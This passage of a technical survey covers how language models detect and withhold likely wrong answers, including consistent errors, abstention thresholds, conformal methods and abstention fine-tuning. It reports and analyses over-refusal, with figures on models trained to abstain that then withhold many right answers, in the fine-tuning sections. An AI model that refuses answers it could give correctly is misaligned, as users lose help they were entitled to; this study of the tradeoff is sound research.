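Semantic entropy collapses largely because of how the group of consistent errors is defined. Every error in the group has an entropy of about zero, so no right answer can have a much lower one, and the AUROC cannot be much above 0.5. The drops in the other three rows are more informative, since those signals do not use repeated samples. The probe did best, but it was trained on graded answers to the same kind of question. A probe trained on trivia questions instead had an AUROC of 0.73 on the consistent errors.

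One possible cause is that a model has learned a strong association that is wrong for the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may complete the sentence with Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

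Some wrong answers depend on an association with the subject of the prompt. To find these, researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as this kind if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 prompts, and 1,406 were of this kind. Existing detectors separated these from right answers with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors.

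These errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, so users may encounter them more often than the average across subjects suggests. However, Cheang and colleagues examined only one answer per prompt and did not test whether the model would repeat it, so the link to consistent errors is plausible but unproven.

How common consistent errors are depends on the model and the questions. In Arana and colleagues' test, 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous (about 8% of all cases), though some would probably have split with more than five samples. In Ding's data, 28% of the GPQA questions were ones that GPT-4.1 got confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, with a vote share of at least 0.8 and at most 30% of samples right. A few of those may be errors in the answer key, since Ding found some questions that looked ambiguous or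 mislabelled. Unanimous errors are therefore worth rereading by hand before attributing them to the model.

Larger models do not seem to make fewer consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that they repeat across samples. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Errors that vary between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that remain as models grow. Ding's small test of Claude models points the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 gave more consistent answers than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

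Disagreement is therefore a good reason to withhold a claim when the question has only one correct answer. But agreement shows only that the model keeps producing the same answer, which is not proof of knowledge.

Tjandra and colleagues train the model to abstain on questions with high semantic entropy and to repeat its own answer on the rest. Their method needs no answer key, but if the model made the same error consistently, it would be trained to repeat that error. Even with an answer key, it is hard to train models to withhold such errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had got wrong, the models learned to refuse 82% of the errors without a strong association but only 33% of those with one.

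### Asking a second model

A different model may not share the same false belief. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

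combined score = (1 − w) · s₁ + w · s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the error scores from the first and second models' probes, and w is the weight that worked best on validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, combining the scores raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model processes the answer only once, whereas comparing samples from both models takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question.

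The second model may help mainly because it knows more. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The best weight on the second model was 0.85 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1 for Qwen2.5-72B, so the first model's own probe contributed nothing when paired with Qwen2.5-72B. A developer who can run such a large model on every answer might do better to use that model to answer the questions.

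Different models can also make the same errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. By chance, they would have matched on about five of the 14 (38%). A system that released an answer whenever the two models agreed would have released those ten wrong answers.

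This is compatible with the figure of 9.6% because Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model got right, while Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Ding's questions also had only four options, which makes matches more likely. Checking against a second model catches many errors, but agreement between two models does not prove that their answer is right, particularly if they were trained on similar text.

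### Repeating the check after each stage of training

The link between agreement and accuracy can weaken during training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. For example, when the most common answer had a vote share of about 0.7, it was right about 70% of the time.

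Their explanation is that pretraining rewards calibration. Suppose a base model has a vote share of 0.7 on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could predict its training text better by putting less probability on its most common answer to such questions. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it in pretraining. But the adjustment requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and calibration was unreliable when the models reasoned step by step.

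Calibration also broke down after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its outputs instead of from predicting text. Such training can concentrate probability on the answers that were already most likely. This sharpening resembles lowering the temperature, but it is built into the model. The table below shows what happens to the bridge answers if training raises each probability to a power, as the temperature formula does.

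| Power | Probability of 1931 | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 4 | 94% | 54% |

The most common answer is 1931 in every row, so if the bridge opened in 1934, the model is as wrong as before. But its answers now disagree less, so disagreement is a weaker sign of the error. If training sharpened the answers to all questions in this way, the most common answers would be as accurate as before, but many more right and wrong answers would tie at a vote share of 1, which would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the model would also start to give answers that it used to withhold.

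Sharpening can happen even when nobody rewards it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examines models trained repeatedly on their own output. In theory, training on exact samples should leave the probabilities unchanged on average. But the standard procedure trained on each answer twice and excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, and each round kept only about 80% of the entropy. At that rate, about a third would remain after five rounds. Training on each answer once and sampling from all tokens kept the entropy flat.

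Researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) cites several studies in which base models, given many attempts at each problem, solved more problems than the same models after reinforcement learning. That would fit with training having made the models more consistent without giving them new abilities. But training can also raise accuracy, and then some of the extra agreement comes from the model being right more often.

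Althoubi's experiment shows how both effects can occur together, although it switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same model and did not involve further training. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the bridge example, if the true year is 1934, six wrong replies give 1931 and one gives 1928, so C is 30/42, or 0.71. With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on the 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons. Accuracy figures alone would not have shown that the remaining errors had become harder to detect.

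A developer should recheck whether disagreement predicts error after every stage of training, using the same questions, number of samples and temperature. The check should measure accuracy, AUROC and the error rate among unanimous answers. If both the share of unanimous answers and their error rate rise, the model's consistency has increased faster than its accuracy.

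## Choosing the threshold for withholding an answer

Even when disagreement predicts error, a developer has to decide how much disagreement is enough to withhold an answer. That threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. The penalty λ is then the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

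p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this average is above 0, which means:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Most benchmarks grade with a penalty λ of 0. A tourist curious about the bridge might set λ at 1, while someone about to have the year carved on a plaque might prefer 9.

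Chow published the rule in 1970 for programs that sort items into classes. In his version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and c for declining to answer, so the program should answer only if p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which requires p to be above 0.8. This is equivalent to λ = 4, because c = 1/(1 + λ).

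*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores answers in a third way, with 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are the original points divided by 1 + λ, with τ = λ/(1 + λ), so the better choice stays the same. Answering earns p − τ on average, which makes τ the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which corresponds to a λ of about 5.7.

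The developer only needs to know whether p is above the threshold τ, not its exact value. Mistakes close to the threshold also lose few points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong decision loses (1 + λ) · |p − τ| points on average. Answering at p = 0.48 when λ = 1 loses only 0.04 points, whereas answering at p = 0.6 when λ = 9 loses 3.

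### Turning a vote share into a probability

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A developer who samples ten answers has only a vote share. If six of the ten answers are 1931, the vote share of 0.6 estimates how often the model says 1931, which can differ a lot from how often such answers are right. The vote share also changes with the sampling temperature and further training.

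The remedy is to measure how often answers with each vote share are right, on questions not used in training and with the same settings as the finished system. The invented results below are for 1,000 such questions, with ten samples each.

| Vote share | Questions | Right | Share right | λ = 1 | λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 150 | 33 | 22% | withhold | withhold |
| 0.5–0.6 | 150 | 78 | 52% | answer | withhold |
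| 0.7–0.8 | 140 | 91 | 65% | answer | withhold |
| 0.9 | 160 | 125 | 78% | answer | withhold |
| 1.0 | 400 | 364 | 91% | answer | answer |

The bridge falls in the second row, so the estimated chance that it opened in 1931 is 52%. At λ = 1, answering earns only 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 points on average, so the system should narrowly favor answering. With 150 questions in the row, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 50%. At λ = 4.5, answering loses 1.64 points on average, so the system should clearly withhold the year.

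The mapping matters most in the fourth row, where the vote share is 0.9 but only 78% of the answers are right. At λ = 4.5 the threshold is 0.82, so a developer who treated the vote share as the chance of being right would release these answers. The 125 right answers would earn 125 points and the 35 wrong ones would lose 157.5.

Raising the penalty also causes far more over-refusal. At λ = 1, the system answers 850 questions, gets 192 wrong and withholds 33 right answers. At λ = 4.5, it makes only 36 errors but withholds 327 right answers, nearly half of the right answers it had. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs either a lower penalty or a signal that separates right from wrong answers better than vote share does.

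### Conformal abstention

Some developers would rather guarantee a limit on the error rate than assign a penalty to each error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold so that the system gives a wrong answer to at most a chosen fraction α of questions. In the experiments, Gemini Pro answered each question once at temperature 0 and ten more times at temperature 0.9. The model then judged how many of the ten answers matched the first, and the system withheld the first answer if the count was below the threshold.

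To choose the cut-off, the developer runs the system on n calibration questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, let w be the number of questions on which the system would release a wrong answer. The method picks the lowest cut-off for which:

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 to both numbers is equivalent to assuming that the model will answer the next question wrongly. This guarantees that the chance of releasing a wrong answer to a new question is at most α. That chance is averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new questions, so an unlucky calibration set can still give a cut-off that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter guarantees that hold with high probability for the particular calibration set the developer has drawn.

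The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from the same stream of user questions satisfy this. A cut-off chosen on trivia questions may fail on medical questions, because the two kinds are not exchangeable.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the agreement score. A poor score still keeps errors within the limit, but the system has to withhold more answers. On puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, with α at 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system withheld 11% of answers when it counted matches and 22% when it used token probability. The two scores performed about equally on trivia questions with short answers.

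The invented table shows how consistent errors limit the method. With α at 5%, w can be at most 49. The unanimous answers include 36 errors, and adding the next row would bring the total to 71, so the system releases only unanimous answers. With α at 3%, w can be at most 29, so even the unanimous answers contain too many errors, and the system must withhold everything to meet the guarantee.

### Limiting the error rate among answers

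With α at 10%, the same system would release every answer with a vote share of at least 0.9. It would give 71 wrong answers on 1,000 questions, or 7.1%, which is within the limit. But it would answer only 560 of them, so 12.7% of its answers would be wrong. A user who reads "at most 10% errors" will probably think that at most 10% of the answers they see are wrong. In an extreme case, a system could answer only 10 out of 100 questions, get five of those wrong and still meet a 5% limit.

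Errors are counted over all questions because the proof requires a measure that never rises when the cut-off does. Raising the cut-off can't increase the number of wrong answers released, but it can increase the risk, which is the error rate among the answers given. For example, if answers with a vote share of 0.9 were more accurate than unanimous ones, withholding them would raise the risk.

A developer can instead limit risk with the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the number of answers released at a given cut-off and the number of those that were wrong. The developer then picks the cut-off that releases the most answers while keeping this upper bound below the target. Trying more cut-offs makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so each has to pass a stricter test. In the invented table, 9% of the unanimous answers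 are wrong. If the developer tries five cut-offs and accepts a 5% chance of a false guarantee overall, the upper bound for those answers is about 13%.

Rushdi, Khan and Akengin apply this method to quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad, in a 2026 workshop paper, *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*. Language models sometimes misquote these texts, and IslamicEval, a 2025 competition that tests systems on the problem, required a label for every passage. Rushdi and colleagues combined seven model outputs for each passage, some published by others and some from their own runs with different model families, and withheld the label when too many disagreed with the majority. They used 60% of the labelled passages to choose the cut-off and the other 40% for testing.

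When the system withheld 44% of labels, 94% of the labels it gave were correct. The risk was therefore 6%, although only about 3.4% of all passages received a wrong label. When it withheld 14%, its accuracy exceeded the best published result in the competition, but that result came from a different set of passages, so the two are not directly comparable. Reaching 94% accuracy left nearly half the passages unlabeled, which may be acceptable for scripture, where a person can look up the verse.

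### Announcing the penalty in the prompt

All these methods apply the threshold outside the model. It would be simpler to state the penalty in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets the score at 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, and instructs the model to maximize its expected reward. A model that followed Chow's rule would answer only when its confidence was at least 99%.

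Wang and colleagues tested whether models behave this way. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and a set of school mathematics problems, announced penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked the models to state their confidence in each answer. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

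They also calculated what would have happened if a program had applied Chow's rule to the confidence each model stated. The table gives some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties (λ) of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 0.91. Scores are average points divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model deciding | Score with the rule applied outside |
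|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with its own stated confidence only 26% of the time. Applying the rule outside the model improved the score of all ten models, but abstaining on every question would have scored higher still, at 0. The models were badly overconfident on this test, so many wrong answers passed even a threshold above 0.9. Stated confidence therefore needs to be mapped to measured accuracy, just as vote share does.

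In other experiments, models responded more to announced penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. The paper also describes a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the size of the penalty. Training with the threshold in the prompt has not reliably made models follow it.

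### I-CALM

The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to state its confidence, gives the points for each outcome, and lists five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. After each abstention, the model has to give its best guess, so the researchers can count how many right answers it withheld.

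The I-CALM prompt was tested on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions that includes many obscure facts. With no special instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. These rates imply that I-CALM led the model to give about 31 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones per hundred questions. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable results. With that instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

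Asking the model to state its confidence seems to protect against over-refusal. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the prompt, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and its abstentions separated wrong answers from right ones less well. Removing the points or the principles raised coverage, but more of the released answers were wrong.

However, the size of the announced reward had little effect. When abstaining earns γ and a wrong answer loses 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if p is above (1 + γ)/2. The table compares this threshold with GPT-5-mini's coverage.

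| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Coverage without principles | Coverage with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 69% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 65% | 61% |

Without any reward for abstaining, coverage was 85%. Mentioning a reward therefore changed the model's behaviour, but quadrupling the reward had little further effect. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, with the reward at 0.4, left coverage at 69% even though 43% of the answers were wrong. Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining has the strongest effect of the three payoffs, because coverage fell when they raised it to 40 points. But at that setting no answer could be worth giving, and the model still released 68% of its correct answers.

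A threshold on stated confidence, applied outside the model, is a fairer baseline for I-CALM than a prompt with no instructions. At equal coverage, 32% of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong with the threshold and 36% with I-CALM. I-CALM did slightly better than the threshold on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better on Llama 3 8B, where it reduced the share of wrong answers from 57% to 52%. Most of its reported average advantage comes from Llama. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder test, the I-CALM prompt made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini, which got 87% of its answers wrong with or without it.

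The prompt can also be combined with a Clopper–Pearson limit on risk. Zong and colleagues used a fifth of PopQA to choose a cut-off for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and tested it on the rest. With a 30% limit, the system released 43% of answers, and 24% of those released were wrong. With a 10% limit, no cut-off passed, so the system withheld every answer. With a 20% limit, it released 25% of answers when the prompt gave only the points, but 16% when the prompt also included the principles.

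## Fine-tuning on examples of answering and abstaining

Models respond weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt, so a developer may want to build the decision into the model itself. The most direct way is supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on pairs of questions and target replies. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every question a correct answer as its target, even if the model never learned the fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches a model to guess, because none of the examples admits ignorance. Abstention training adds such examples in four steps:

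1. The model answers every question in a training set, once or several times.
2. A program uses those answers to label each question "answer" or "abstain".
3. The program writes the target replies. For "answer" this is the correct answer or the model's own, and for "abstain" it is a sentence such as "I don't know".
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the questions and target replies.

The last step minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is:

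L = −Σ_t ln P(y_t | question, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the t-th token of the target reply. Minimizing the loss raises the probability that the model gives to the target reply, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on questions that resemble the "abstain" examples. Most of the methods below date from 2024 or shortly before, and their developers tested them on models of at most 13 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

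### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to label a training question is by whether the model's single answer to it is right. In R-Tuning, the model answers each training question once, and a program compares the answer with the answer key. The main version always uses the correct answer as the target, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A variant replaces the answer to each "unsure" question with one of 16 phrases such as "It is impossible to know", and only this variant trains the model to abstain.

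A label based on a single answer is noisy. If the bridge opened in 1931 and the program samples one answer at temperature 1, it sets the label to "answer" 60% of the time and "abstain" 40% of the time. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) reduced this noise by sampling several answers and setting the label to "abstain" if too few were right.

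R-Tuning-U, a second method from Zhang and colleagues, uses disagreement among the model's answers instead of an answer key. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7. The method then computes the entropy of the answers as strings and labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". Fixing the share at half is a weakness. If a model gets 80% of the training questions right, the "unsure" half can include at most the 20% it got wrong, so at least 30% of all questions are labeled "unsure" even though the model got them right.

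Tjandra and colleagues instead use semantic entropy with an adjustable threshold. The table shows the label each method would give the bridge question when the model answers 1931 six times, 1934 three times and 1928 once.

| Source of the label | If the bridge opened in 1931 | If it opened in 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | answer, 60% of the time | answer, 30% of the time |
| At least half of ten answers right | answer | abstain |
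| String entropy, upper half abstains | depends on the other questions | the same |
| Semantic entropy above 0.75 | abstain | abstain |

Only the first two methods can react to the true year, so labels based on entropy cannot teach a model to withhold consistent errors.

Some systems retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to such systems and also trains on questions with documents in the prompt. The label should then depend on what the model can answer with those documents, since a document may supply a fact the model never learned.

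### The semantic entropy experiment

Tjandra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They took 2,000 questions for training and 500 for validation from each of four sets: TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (Google searches) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, given without the passages). They ran every experiment twice, once with answers in full sentences and once with answers of a few words.

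For every training question, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1. If the semantic entropy of the ten was above the threshold, the target reply was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it was the answer given at temperature 0.1.

The researchers tried nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.25. The bridge question, with an entropy of 0.90, would be an example of abstaining at a threshold of 0.75 and an example of answering at 1.00. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each threshold and kept the one that did best on the validation questions. Grading those questions requires an answer key, so the method still needs some reference answers, though far fewer.

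The table gives the average accuracy-engagement distance on the validation questions. This score counts both wrong answers and missed right answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Full sentences | A few words |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| R-Tuning | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| R-Tuning-U | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.364 | 0.428 |

Tjandra and colleagues say their method cut hallucination by up to 30.1% for long answers and 8.7% for short ones. Those percentages are reductions in this distance, not in the number of wrong answers, and each compares semantic entropy with the weaker of the two R-Tuning methods. For long answers, the weaker method was R-Tuning-U, whose string entropy is sensitive to wording. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the distance fell by only 4% for long answers and 8% for short ones.

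Semantic entropy is therefore a better source of labels than string entropy for sentences, but the experiment gives only modest support for training on it. The researchers suspect that 2,000 training examples were too few and that their fine-tuning method changed too little of the model, which could not fit the examples exactly.

### How over-refusal enters

Fine-tuning on these labels can make models give far fewer right answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, quote results from Cheng and colleagues in which accuracy fell by more than a third on two tests, from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions.

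The abstaining variant of R-Tuning had a similar tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions such as where a person was born. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B answered every question and got 66.5% right. After training with abstentions, it answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. It gave about 28 fewer wrong answers and 28 fewer right answers per hundred questions.

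Zhu and colleagues identify two causes. One is that similar questions can have opposite labels. In the training data, they found many "abstain" questions for which the model's hidden states were almost identical to those for an "answer" question, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. This can easily happen when the label depends on whether the model's answer is correct. If a model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, a slight change can reverse their order and turn a right answer into a wrong one.

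Suppose the model cannot tell a hundred such questions apart, and it got 60 of them right. The training set then has 60 examples of answering and 40 of abstaining, and the model minimizes its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 on every question. At temperature 0 it still answers if it puts the other 0.6 on a single answer. But if the developer includes every abstention example twice, the training set has 80 examples of abstaining and 60 of answering, and the probability of "I don't know" rises to 0.57. The model then abstains on all hundred questions, including the 60 it got right.

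More generally, let p be the share of similar questions that the model gets right, and let each abstention example appear k times. The probability of "I don't know" becomes:

s = k(1 − p) / (k(1 − p) + p)

This is below one half only if p is above k/(1 + k), which is Chow's threshold with k in place of the error penalty λ. In this simplified case, adding copies of the abstention examples has the same effect as raising the penalty for a wrong answer. The mix of examples therefore sets a threshold even if the developer did not choose one.

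The other cause is that the labels describe the model before fine-tuning, but its answers change during training. In the ParaRel experiment, LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of the questions right before any fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the training questions were similar, the labels taught the model to abstain on about a quarter of them, even though it could soon have answered that quarter correctly.

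Zhu and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that it already answered well, then retesting it on the rest. Among questions with a score below 0.5, 69% improved on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with only 12% on TriviaQA.

Much of that gap probably comes from the scoring. The MMLU score was the probability of the correct option, which nearly always changes a little. The TriviaQA score was the share of ten sampled answers that were right, which can stay at zero. An improved score may also remain below 0.5, so the 69% figure overstates how many labels became wrong.

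### Selecting and weighting the examples

Zhu and colleagues propose CRaFT, which removes examples likely to cause either problem. It first gives each question a success score and measures how consistent the model's answers are. After the trial fine-tuning, it discards low-scoring questions whose scores rose, because their "abstain" labels may become wrong during training. From the remaining questions, it picks the high-scoring ones with the most consistent answers as examples of answering, and the low-scoring ones with the least consistent answers as examples of abstaining. This leaves a gap between the two groups, so fewer similar questions have opposite labels.

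CRaFT's selection tends to leave consistent errors out of the abstention examples, so the model gets little training in withholding them.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all questions. Questions that received neither a right nor a wrong answer are abstentions.

| Version | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
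| Prompt permits "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Correctness labels | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

On MMLU, CRaFT clearly did better than the prompt, with more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Whether it did better than correctness labels depends on the penalty for an error, because it gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but also about 11 fewer right ones. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the two nearly tie, with CRaFT at 43.7 points per hundred questions and correctness labels at 42.3. A higher penalty favours CRaFT. On both tests, CRaFT withheld more right answers than the method it was meant to improve, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a cure for over-refusal. Its advantage over that method comes from withholding more wrong answers as well.

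Both trained versions used four abstention examples for every example of answering. Before selection, about 37% of the MMLU questions had a score below 0.5, so this mix gives each abstention example roughly seven times its natural weight. According to the formula above, the model should then answer only if it has about an 87% chance of being right. But the version trained on correctness labels answered 85% of the MMLU questions and got a quarter of those wrong. The formula assumes that the model treats similar questions as identical, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Developers can still tune the mix by training several versions with different proportions and comparing the right and wrong answers that each one withholds.

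*GRAIT* (2025), a later method from members of the same group, selects examples by their gradients. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's weights, so a developer can use gradients to look for abstention examples that would interfere with right answers. GRAIT also adjusts how much each example counts during fine-tuning. The paper reports fewer hallucinations and less over-refusal, but lists as a limitation that the method does not track how an example's influence changes during training.

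Another precaution is to change less of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in Llama-3-8B has about 16.8 million entries. The adapter matrices A and B, at the size Tjandra and colleagues used, have about 65,500 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. A small adapter limits how much fine-tuning can change the model, but it may be too small to learn to distinguish known from unknown questions.

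The evidence that adapters preserve correct answers is indirect. Zhu and colleagues used adapters for MMLU and retrained all the weights for TriviaQA. Fine-tuning without abstention examples raised Llama-3's accuracy on MMLU from 66.8% to 69.5% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%. This is consistent with the idea that retraining all the weights harms accuracy more, but the type of question and the training settings also differed. A fair test would use both methods on the same questions.

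### A default "can't answer" circuit

Research on the internal workings of a language model suggests what abstention training might be changing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied what determines whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular concepts, and traced how these features affect each other.

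The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group, so the model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It did not recognize the name Michael Batkin, so the "can't answer" features stayed active and it declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

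This circuit could produce both kinds of mistake. A familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact, so the model makes up an answer. If the name suppresses the refusal too weakly, the model declines even though it has the fact.

Abstention training may work partly by strengthening the model's default of abstaining or by changing which names suppress it. A stronger default would raise abstention on every question, while a change in which names suppress it would mainly affect questions the model cannot answer. This is an inference, because the fine-tuning experiments described here did not examine the internal features involved.

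### Tracing abstention to single examples

A model's tendency to abstain also depends on the ordinary examples in its fine-tuning data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that affect this tendency most and tested the effect of changing them. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and a general training set of 64,000 examples.

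To rank the examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how a small increase in one example's weight would change the model's behaviour:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f measures how likely the model is to give abstaining replies to 300 unanswerable questions, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight would make abstention more likely. In one example near the bottom of the ranking, the prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the target reply compared them anyway.

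Luo and colleagues took 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking, or 2.5% of the data. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their replies, and retrained each model from the start. Deleting and reweighting had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as agreement to help made the models abstain less.

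The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-7B. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

| Replies rewritten as abstentions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 77% |
| 1,600 random examples | 50% | 73% |
| 1,600 from the top of the ranking | 60% | 71% |
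| 1,600 from the bottom of the ranking | 63% | 68% |

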